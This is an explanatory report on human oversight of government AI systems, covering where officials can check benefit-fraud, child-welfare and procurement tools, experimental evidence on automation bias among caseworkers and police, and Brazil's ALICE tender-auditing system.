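# Human oversight of AI in public services: anti-corruption, service delivery and disaster management

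## What is human oversight, and at which points can a person check a government AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which a person with authority can understand, correct, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Governments rely on it in work such as auditing contracts, paying benefits and forecasting wildfires. Laws and guidelines often require oversight but usually don't specify what the overseer should do, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. This matters because even a conscientious official can miss most of a system's errors by checking the wrong thing or checking too late.

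*Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, includes examples from anti-corruption, service delivery and disaster management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published it in September 2025. In anti-corruption work, Portugal's Court of Audit is introducing AI-based risk assessment so that its auditors can start with the most critical public contracts. In service delivery, the Swedish Public Employment Service uses a tool called BÄR to predict a jobseeker's chances of finding work and guide decisions on what support to offer. In disaster management, the Canadian province of Alberta uses data on past fires, weather and ecology to forecast the likelihood of wildfires across its protected forests, and the authorities use the forecasts to put resources in place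 beforehand.

A quarter of those 200 uses are meant to detect improper transactions or assess integrity risks. About 15% tailor services to individual needs, and another 15% forecast future conditions. Public services, civic participation and justice have the most cases. The OECD found its cases through desk research, meetings with officials and open calls, and warns against generalising from them.

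The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, whose data mostly cover 2023 and 2024, reports that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government. Twenty-seven used it in public services and 12 for oversight and accountability. The United States did not take part, but its own inventory listed 3,611 federal uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the trade outlet FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and greater use, and also from NASA, which had reported a huge jump.

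The OECD found that these systems often run on fixed rules or on established machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in past records, and less often on the text-generating models behind chatbots. Officials often receive a risk score, which is a number used to rank cases for attention, or an alert that a contract, claim or event looks suspicious or dangerous and that someone should examine it.

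### What counts as oversight

A person can watch an AI system's outputs without overseeing the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, therefore distinguishes a person's presence from their effect. It calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) uses the term "nominal oversight" for cases where an official formally reviews outputs but lacks the capacity or authority to contest them.

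Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override its recommendations, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was right. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS, which describes the case, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the overseer must have the information needed to judge the output, be free in practice to depart from it, and have what the researchers call fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to protect the people affected more than wanting to process cases quickly. The Polish advisers formally had a way to intervene, but little of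 what the other three conditions require.

Officials and researchers usually describe the overseer as being in, on or over the loop. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results. For example, if a housing benefit is renewed yearly, an official in the loop signs off every renewal. An official on the loop checks a queue of unusual cases while renewals go out automatically, and can halt the run. The head of the service, who is over the loop, sets the rules and studies the quarterly figures.

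Official documents use these terms differently, which matters when comparing them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, uses the term "human-in-command". In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains this as high-level supervision, and it comes closest to human over the loop. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, treats "over" and "on" the loop as synonyms. It also has a category for no oversight, human out of the loop, and gives a shop's automatic product recommendations as an example.

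*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volumes rise. Watching for exceptions preserves speed, but the watcher's attention fades. Reviewing totals works for any number of cases but reveals harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining these forms of oversight according to the stakes, with approval of each decision only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable.

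Terms like "human in the loop" seem sensible, but they mostly describe where a person stands relative to a system that is already running. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) makes the related point that such models mark particular moments of human involvement, and that oversight extends beyond them. People are also involved when they agree to buy the system, choose its data and read complaints about it. Following a single decision from start to finish helps show what these people can do.

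### One benefit claim, six points of oversight

Suppose a benefits agency plans to use an AI system to find fraudulent claims, and one honest claimant is a cleaner whose hours and pay change from week to week. The system will compare every claim with other records, give it a risk score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. This may lead to an adverse decision, which refuses, cuts or reclaims a benefit, or penalises the claimant. People can act at six points: when the agency authorises the system's use, chooses data and thresholds, reviews an individual case, monitors results, hears appeals, and audits or stops the system.

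**Authorising the use.** Before a system is used, someone with the power to reject it decides whether the agency should have it at all. It helps to ask what problem the system would solve and whether something simpler would do. The British government's AI Playbook, which the OECD cites, tells officials to be open to concluding that AI is not the best answer. In Canada, federal departments must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels based on how reversible its effects are, how long they last, how vulnerable the people affected are and what recourse exists.

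At this point a person can catch an unlawful purpose, a use with no plausible benefit, or a plan to experiment on people whom a mistake would seriously harm. Nobody can yet see how the system will treat the cleaner, because all the evidence comes from tests and promises. Darapaneni and colleagues add that impact assessments tend to turn into checklists that agencies rarely revisit. Advisers may also lack the power to change or stop a system. The British exams regulator Ofqual had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

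**Choosing data and thresholds.** This step involves at least two policy decisions, though an agency may be tempted to treat them as engineering and leave them to the supplier. The first is which records the system learns from. If past investigators concentrated on people with irregular pay, they will have found more fraud among them, and a cleaner with irregular pay will start with a higher score than an equally honest office worker. The second is the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. Lowering it generally means fewer false negatives (bad cases that raise no alert) but more false positives (alerts about cases that are in order).

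The Singaporean framework gives the example of Suade Labs, a firm that sells compliance software to banks. Suade tuned its model to prefer false positives, then learned that some users wanted the opposite, so it kept a person over the loop to adjust the balance. In a benefits system, the same setting determines how many honest people the state flags for each fraud it finds. An official who sees error rates broken down by group before launch can catch a skew against people with irregular incomes, but not the unusual individual case. A setting that is right on average will still be wrong for some people, and a threshold chosen on last year's claims may fit next year's badly.

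**Reviewing the single case.** The system has flagged the cleaner's claim because declared income and tax records disagree for one month, and a caseworker opens the file. Most people picture this kind of review when they hear "human oversight". Its advantage is that the caseworker can learn things that are in no database. For example, a phone call might establish that an employer paid December's wages in January. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can still act before the output takes effect.

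A caseworker reviewing individual claims sees only those the system flags. A single file cannot show, for example, that people with irregular pay are flagged three times as often as others, because such a pattern appears only across many cases. The review can also become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or selective adherence, which means following the system's advice mainly when it fits what the official already believes. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence, and the EDPS expects little from simply adding a person.

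**Monitoring results.** Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time checks on single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people watch aggregate results over days or weeks and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. In the benefits agency, an analyst might notice that caseworkers dismiss nearly all alerts about hourly workers, or that the number of alerts has doubled since a change in the tax forms. A correction then applies to all later cases, but the cleaner may already have received the letter.

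Monitoring also depends on knowing the truth about past cases, which an agency normally knows, if at all, only for the claims it investigated. An undetected fraudulent claim appears in the statistics as an ordinary paid claim.

**Hearing appeals.** The cleaner gets a demand for repayment and objects. The cleaner knows more about their own wages than anyone else involved so far, so an appeal can bring up facts that the data and threshold did not account for and the caseworker missed. For an appeal to work, the person must receive an explanation detailed enough to dispute, and the official who hears it must be able to reverse the decision. Fifty appeals about wages paid in the wrong month are evidence of a fault in the system, which an agency can find by reading its appeals together but may never notice if it settles them one at a time.

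Appeals correct only one type of error, though, because no one complains when the agency pays a fraudulent claim. Many people with a good case also never object, because the sum is small, the letter is frightening or the form is too hard. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that harm from algorithms is often small for each person but large in total, and that individual grievance procedures handle this kind of harm worst.

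**Auditing or stopping the system.** An auditor can re-examine cases that everyone else treated as settled, checking whether caseworkers' reviews were genuine and sampling claims that raised no alert. Such sampling is the only way in this sequence to look deliberately for false negatives. Internal auditors have access to the system but lack independence, and independent outside auditors struggle to get that access. Audits are also periodic, and the system keeps running between them.

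An auditor might not have the power to suspend an AI system. Someone must have that power, and the agency must have another way to do the work in the meantime. Suspending the system protects only future claimants. If a claimant has already repaid money they never owed, someone must also review the old decisions and refund it.

Few governments have checks at every stage. In the OECD survey, 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment, 12 had internal committees to review AI use and 11 carried out audits afterwards. Only eight had a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints, the least common of the four checks. The question covered AI in government specifically, so a country without such a channel may still have ordinary administrative appeals.

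### What reviewing alerts can achieve: a worked example

Suppose the same agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The system does well by one common measure. It sorts 94,850 claims correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

The alerts look different from the caseworker's side. Eighty per cent of 1,000 gives 800 correct alerts. Five per cent of 99,000 gives 4,950 wrong ones. Precision, the share of alerts that prove correct, is therefore

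800 ÷ (800 + 4,950) = 13.9%.

About six in seven alerts concern an honest person, though the system is not especially bad. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than correct ones. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same error rates would give a precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 64%. To predict how a system will behave, an official should ask for its precision on the agency's own caseload, because a general accuracy figure does not show what share of alerts are wrong.

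Review takes 20 minutes per alert, so 5,750 alerts need about 1,900 hours, a little more than one person's working year. The agency wanted the system because checking every claim by hand would take over 33,000 hours. If the caseworkers recognise all 800 real frauds but wrongly confirm 10% of the false alerts, the agency accuses 495 honest people. If they are tired, rushed or too trusting and wrongly confirm 60%, it accuses 2,970. Nearly four in five of the people it accuses are then innocent, even though caseworkers formally reviewed the alerts, as they did in the first case.

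The agency would find it hard to tell these two offices apart from its caseworkers' decisions alone. Suppose it measures the system by the share of alerts that caseworkers confirm. The careful office confirms 1,295 of 5,750 alerts (23%) and the careless one confirms 3,770 (66%), so the system appears to work much better in the careless office. Monitoring based on reviewers' own verdicts cannot expose their errors, so the agency needs an independent check, such as a second, blind review of a sample or the outcomes of appeals. Appeals alone are not enough. If one in five of the 495 wrongly accused people appealed and all of them won, 396 wrong accusations would stand.

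Reviewing alerts more carefully will not find the 200 frauds that raised no alert. They are among 94,250 unflagged claims, or roughly one in 470. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those claims at random would spend over 300 hours, expect to find two frauds, and have about a one-in-eight chance of finding none. Such a sample can indicate whether the system misses a little fraud or a lot, but it is a poor way to find individual cases.

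Raising the threshold can achieve what the reviewers cannot. For example, the system might then flag 60% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong alerts | 4,950 | 990 |
| Precision | 14% | 38% |
| Review time | about 1,900 hours | 530 hours |
| Honest people accused if reviewers wrongly confirm 10% | 495 | 99 |
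| Honest people accused if reviewers wrongly confirm 60% | 2,970 | 594 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 |

With the higher threshold, even the careless office accuses 594 honest people, not many more than the careful office accused with the lower one. Raising the threshold therefore helps honest claimants almost as much as a sixfold improvement in the caseworkers would. It also leaves another 200 frauds undetected. Whether to accept that is a political judgement, and someone accountable should make it openly. The EDPS's preference for real-time oversight is easy to accept for a single grave decision, but judging by these figures, earlier choices, such as where to set the threshold, may matter at least as much in a system that handles hundreds of thousands of claims.

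### Four questions for choosing the point

No agency can have a person carefully check every case at every point, so it has to choose where to use human checks. The Singaporean framework starts with the probability and severity of harm. A footnote lists further considerations, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible for a human to take part. Canada's assessment uses similar factors.

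The harder a harm is to reverse, the less an agency can rely on appeals and audits. Auditing a sound contract wastes some weeks of work. A benefit stopped in error can be repaid, although back pay may not restore a lost tenancy. A family that never received a flood warning cannot be warned after the flood.

The time available for a human check varies widely. Procurement auditors may have months, while people responding to a flash flood may have minutes. The Singaporean framework gives high-speed financial trading as a case where having a human in the loop is not feasible. When time is short, officials can make the decision in advance by agreeing on a trigger, a threshold that starts an action, such as releasing relief money, when a forecast passes it. Short deadlines and irreversible harm often occur together, which makes human review both more important and harder to carry out.

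The number of cases affects where a person can check an AI system. According to the OECD, Brazil's Alice system, which scans public procurement for signs of fraud and error, analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. People can examine 203 cases closely. For the rest, they have to apply their judgement by setting the rules for what gets flagged and reviewing samples of what does not.

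Besides a legal right to object, an affected person needs to know that a decision was made, understand roughly why, and be able to reach someone who can change it before the damage is done. A company under suspicion over a large contract will probably have a lawyer, and the cleaner may have a helpline. A household outside the area that a flood forecast marked as dangerous does not know that a decision was made, and may find out only when it is flooded.

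## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers often miss the system's mistakes. In a 2025 experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers who help people apply for food aid got fewer than one question in five right when a chatbot had suggested a wrong answer. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania did better. They followed a computer's risk score less often when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It seems to matter a lot whether reviewers have good information besides the system's output and whether their employer lets them act on it.

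The concern that people will miss automated systems' mistakes is older than AI. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) says Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Darapaneni and colleagues recount later aviation research that documented automation bias in flight crews, who cross-checked less when automation was present. A reviewer can err by acting on a bad alert or by overlooking a problem because no alert appeared. Experiments in public services have mostly tested bad advice, so there is less evidence about overlooked problems. The size of the bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a figure from one office may not hold in another.

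### Experiments on officials

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran an influential series of experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, since participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

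The second experiment, conducted with members of the public, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They suspected that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

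The experiments showed no automation bias, but they compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so they don't rule out that people trust both too much.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read up to three short scenarios about a fleeing suspect, each with a map showing two places where they could intercept the suspect. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. Some recommendations matched what officers had told the researchers they would expect, for example that people who rob cash machines usually make for the motorway, and others did not. Some recommendations, chosen at random, came with a one-sentence explanation.

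On a seven-point scale, officers rated advice that fitted their professional judgement about 0.4 points more trustworthy. Explaining the advice raised its rating by 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though this result was only just statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that in front-line work, confirmation bias is a bigger danger than automation bias. Officers will tend to resist advice that clashes with their experience, but will not correct an error that matches their prejudice.

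That seems plausible, but the experiment can't measure how many errors officers catch, because neither location was right or wrong. Officers gave even the advice that contradicted their judgement an average trust score of 4.7 to 5.0 out of 7, so they were hardly sceptical of it. The researchers also point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of reliable systems, whereas these officers had used theirs for a few minutes.

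Some evidence suggested that professionals would catch the system's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts a task like their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to judge something they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether an offender would reoffend. Two larger experiments with professionals had less encouraging results.

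### When the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who had four years' experience on average, help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food stamp scheme, but officials decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. The researchers based the questions on errors that quality-control reviewers had found in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed in advance how many of those suggestions were wrong.

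Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without suggestions, 57% with a chatbot that was right 53–73% of the time, and 76% with one that was almost perfect. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which some participants had seen one. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly on their own, 73% after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. Random guessing would have given 20–25%.

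| | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Right with no suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Right after a correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Right after a wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| Accuracy a chatbot needs to break even | 81% | 56% | 17% |

The last row follows from the three above it. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot must be right more than four times as often as it is wrong to help overall. Caseworkers know little about the hard questions, so even a bad chatbot helps there. The 81% threshold is rough because it is based on only four easy questions. Still, it suggests that an agency could see a sizeable average improvement while its staff got worse at the questions they used to answer well. The real chatbot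 that inspired the study scored between 76% and 82% on the same sets of questions, although it may have done better on the easy ones.

The caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions whatever the quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. The caseworkers also rejected good advice, and still got 35% of the hard questions wrong when the chatbot was always right. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore probably lead them to reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

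More than a third of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

The other large experiment concerned discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying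 on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. They followed the recommendations 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing between two applicants at random would match a clear recommendation about half the time, so participants were not following the systems blindly. They also departed from the fair system's advice, which reduced gender bias but not nationality bias because Germans still preferred Germans and Italians still preferred Italians.

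The way the experiment paid participants probably affected their choices. In the hiring version, they earned more if the applicant they picked had done well at adding up numbers, and in the lending version, they earned more if the applicant had repaid more. The generic system predicted these results with about 91% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the fair one, so participants who wanted to maximise their earnings had no reason to prefer the fair advice. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Some may therefore have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it, a problem that better detection would not fix.

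### Records from two agencies

Experiments last minutes, and participants' jobs are not at risk. Records from working agencies partly make up for these limits, but it is harder to tell from them which decisions were right.

Polish clerks could override the jobseeker algorithm but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of jobseekers were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where help was most restricted. The algorithm worked from fixed sets of answers. For example, a jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work had to be one of 22 options.

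A 1% override rate would be fine if the algorithm were right 99% of the time, but the rate alone doesn't show whether it was. Clerks accepted its choices because they lacked time and feared their supervisors, reasons unrelated to whether the category was correct. The ministry also had little reason to welcome frequent overrides, since it had introduced the tool partly to reduce local discretion. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that the tool's supporters presented it as a way to standardise assessments across the country.

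The best-known case of reviewers catching a system's mistakes is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call workers decide whether to investigate allegations of abuse or neglect. The county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of items of administrative data about a family into one risk score, and its guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation for the highest scores. For a time, a fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to study whether staff followed the wrong scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

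Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, these workers had heard the call, and as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study, they could look up the correct records themselves. A family's file might show a history that didn't match the score. This also limits how widely the result applies. If a model has learned a skewed pattern from past investigations, every record in the file can be accurate and nothing will look out of place. Reviewers who are good at spotting faulty inputs may miss that kind of error entirely.

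Time and the treatment of overrides could explain the rest of the difference. The hotline workers' job already included weighing each call, and the score was there to help when the call left gaps. The Polish clerks had to make time for a second opinion that their managers hadn't asked for. Allegheny's approval rule also did not stop workers from departing from wrong scores. Having to justify an override may be harmless, or even useful, when the supervisor treats it as an ordinary request, but the Polish clerks expected to have to defend themselves. This explanation is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because the two agencies have different work and different stakes, and no one assigned the conditions at random.

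Reliance can also change over time. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. High agreement with a system, or better decisions, in the first months may therefore not last. Thea Snow's interviews with front-line public servants, summarised in The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing*, also cast doubt on the idea that staff normally defer to a tool. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. However, these are the staff's own accounts and may be inaccurate, as the Los Angeles caseworkers were poor judges of the advice they were getting.

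### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He points out that these policies assume people are able to oversee algorithmic decisions. If they mostly can't, the requirement gives little protection but still reassures the public and the agency's lawyers, so the agency can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to reject. When the system then harms someone, the front-line official who approved the decision can be blamed, while the managers who bought the system and the firm that built it get less scrutiny.

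Green proposes making institutional oversight the central safeguard, rather than simply removing the reviewer (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public could review both before the system went live.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), whose title plays on "greenwashing", extends this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". It traces the loop back to remote-controlled machines, where sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. A benefits decision has no such return path. In everyday use, being "kept in the loop" means being informed, usually without doing anything. A supplier can exploit this ambiguity by describing someone who merely receives information as someone in control. The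 paper suggests asking what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence for it. Its argument is about language, and it has no new data on how common the practice is.

Defenders of AI-assisted decisions can point out that officials also make mistakes and discriminate without AI. The Los Angeles caseworkers got half the questions wrong on their own, and those questions reflected errors made in real cases by government eligibility workers, who have more SNAP training than the caseworkers. In the Commission's experiment, professionals acted on their own preferences about applicants just as much without AI as with it, so removing the system would not have made them fair.

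But Green only needs to show that a reviewer does not make a bad system safe, and the same two experiments support that. He doesn't need to claim that unaided officials are good at their jobs. The reply does establish that an agency should test the official alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases, and see which makes the fewest serious errors.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Adding people reduced performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination outperformed both when the people were at least as good as the AI. This fits the two American cases. Hotline workers had information that could correct the score, while many of the caseworkers were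 worse at answering the questions than the chatbot.

The Los Angeles caseworkers became more accurate as their chatbot did, up to a plateau, but they fell further behind the chatbot because they rejected some of its correct answers. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes further than the evidence they cite, since a team can be less accurate than its AI and still be improving.

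Green's point about blame holds despite all these replies, because an official who catches some errors can still be blamed for errors that no one in that position could have caught.

### What makes review better

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a weak record. They had no significant effect on how much the Dutch police officers trusted the advice. In the Commission's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected the applicant's grade, so users of the generic system could see when it lowered a woman's grade because she was a woman. Participants still followed the generic system as often as the fair one. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped a little, but they clearly didn't help enough.

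Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation looks more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that they also found people liked and trusted such designs less than ones that let them see the answer straight away. An agency that asks its staff which interface they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects claimants less. Deciding first also means doing the whole job by hand each time, which would lose much of the time saved in an office with thousands of routine alerts, so it makes more sense for a small number of serious decisions.

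Warnings about a system's limits have done little so far, and Gosciak and colleagues, who reviewed earlier tests, worry that a warning could also make people distrust accurate advice. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing word-for-word citations of the rules, which would let a caseworker check an answer against the source. If reviewers have time to read them, these citations could serve a similar purpose to the independent records at the Allegheny hotline.

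Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five job candidates, with simulated AI advice that was sometimes racially biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. The reduction is modest, and the effect of a single exercise before a laboratory task may wear off over months of casework.

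The largest measured improvement came from better advice. In Los Angeles, the weakest chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points and the strongest by 27, although the way caseworkers reviewed the suggestions did not change. In the Commission's experiment, removing gender from the model reduced gender bias, whereas a warning about the discriminatory version had not. Like the earlier benefits example, both results support fixing the system before it reaches the reviewer. However, the nationality result shows that reviewers can reintroduce a bias that the designers had removed.

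The effect of incentives and authority is harder to judge. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and performance targets that don't penalise officials for overriding it. Participants in the Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override. These proposals are sensible, and the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors suggests that they matter. But neither large experiment varied the penalty for overriding, so it is still unknown how many more errors officials would catch without one.

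## Who should check the alerts of an AI system that looks for corruption?

Auditors who don't answer to the office running a tender should check the serious alerts about it, and someone else should recheck a sample of the alerts they reject. Brazil's experience with ALICE, a system that scans federal tenders every day, supports both measures. In 2025 the Defence Ministry's own control office received 29 ALICE reports that raised a concern about a purchase and rejected the concern in 28 of them. Either most of the alerts were poor or the office was lenient towards its own ministry.

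### From tender to audit

ALICE, a Portuguese acronym for an analyser of tenders, contracts and notices, belongs to the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits Brazil's federal executive and investigates corruption in it. The system began as a checklist that auditors in the state of Mato Grosso drew up in 2014 of 21 ways in which tender documents often restrict competition, according to *Alice* (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022). Developers turned 13 of them into automated tests, tried these on about 141,000 past tenders and shelved the ones that performed worst.

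The system now runs 37 tests, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues in *ALICE*. Each morning it collects new purchases from the federal procurement portal, the official gazette and the portals of several state-owned companies, and it analyses them twice a day. Some tests search the tender documents for wording that may shut out competitors, such as a specification so detailed that only one supplier could meet it. Others compare the purchase with government records from 46 databases and can show, for example, that a supplier is barred from public contracts. A further test works out a normal price range from earlier government purchases, allowing for quantity and location, and flags prices that look too high. Much of this technology is fairly simple. The text tests, for instance, look for set patterns of characters.

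ALICE then emails reports to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies. For the most critical alerts, it also opens a task in the CGU's audit system, and an auditor must confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Rocha and colleagues say the value of the purchase is one of the criteria for opening a task. They also say the audit takes only eight days from the tender's publication, so the buyer can often correct a fault before bidding starts. A conventional audit takes about 400 days. ALICE's role gives it no power to cancel a tender or choose a winner, unlike the role that Albania's government has announced for its virtual minister, Diella.

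The CGU released the tool to all its auditors in 2015 but left each department free to ignore it, and by 2018 it had fallen into disuse. According to Rocha and colleagues, the problem was the lack of a formal procedure that every department had to follow, and the office found nothing wrong with the technology. Use recovered after the CGU redesigned the procedure and connected the alerts to its audit system.

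Most alerts still get no formal audit. In 2021 ALICE raised 4,528 alerts about bodies that the CGU audits, and the audit system has recorded analyses for 646 of them, or one in seven. Auditors may have settled some of the others with a phone call. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), its annual report for 2025, counts 8,790 purchases with alerts at the bodies it audits, and 317 preventive audits. Those audits covered purchases worth over 35 billion reais, an average of more than 110 million per audit. Putting scarce auditors on the largest purchases makes sense, but they are then unlikely to check the tenders of an official who rigs many small ones.

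### How the comptroller counts savings

The CGU credits ALICE's alerts with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth more than 9.7 billion reais between 2019 and 2022, according to the OECD's *Robot Alice*, an entry in a catalogue of public-sector innovations. The CGU counted only 1.3 billion reais in financial benefits over the same period.

The gap comes mostly from a sensible accounting rule. Under the *Glossário dos conceitos das classes e subclasses* (2020), a glossary for government auditors, a cancelled tender normally does not count as a saving, because the agency will presumably buy the same thing later. Auditors may count the full unpaid value only if they can show that the purchase was unnecessary or technically unsuitable. If a new tender gets the same goods for less, they count the difference, so an agency that cancels a 10-million-real tender and then pays 8 million has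 saved 2 million.

CGU's *Manual de Contabilização de Benefícios* (2019) also requires auditors to show that their recommendation caused the change, attach the calculation and, where possible, subtract what the change cost the agency. They don't subtract the cost of the audit. More senior officials must approve larger sums, and a board of directors decides on anything above 400 million reais, but all of them work for the CGU. An office that cites savings as evidence of its worth would be more convincing if an outsider checked a few of the largest claims.

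Inconsistencies in the 2025 figures show that someone should check the alerts. The minister's foreword to the annual report puts the savings at 2.98 billion reais from 70 separate benefits, while the audit chapter puts them at 2.98 million. The larger figure is more plausible because the 2019 manual counts a benefit only if it exceeds 100,000 reais, so 70 of them would total more than 7 million. However, the CGU issued new rules in 2021 and may have changed that minimum. The audit chapter also says that 193,435 purchases were analysed, but the two groups that supposedly make up this total add up to 284,279.

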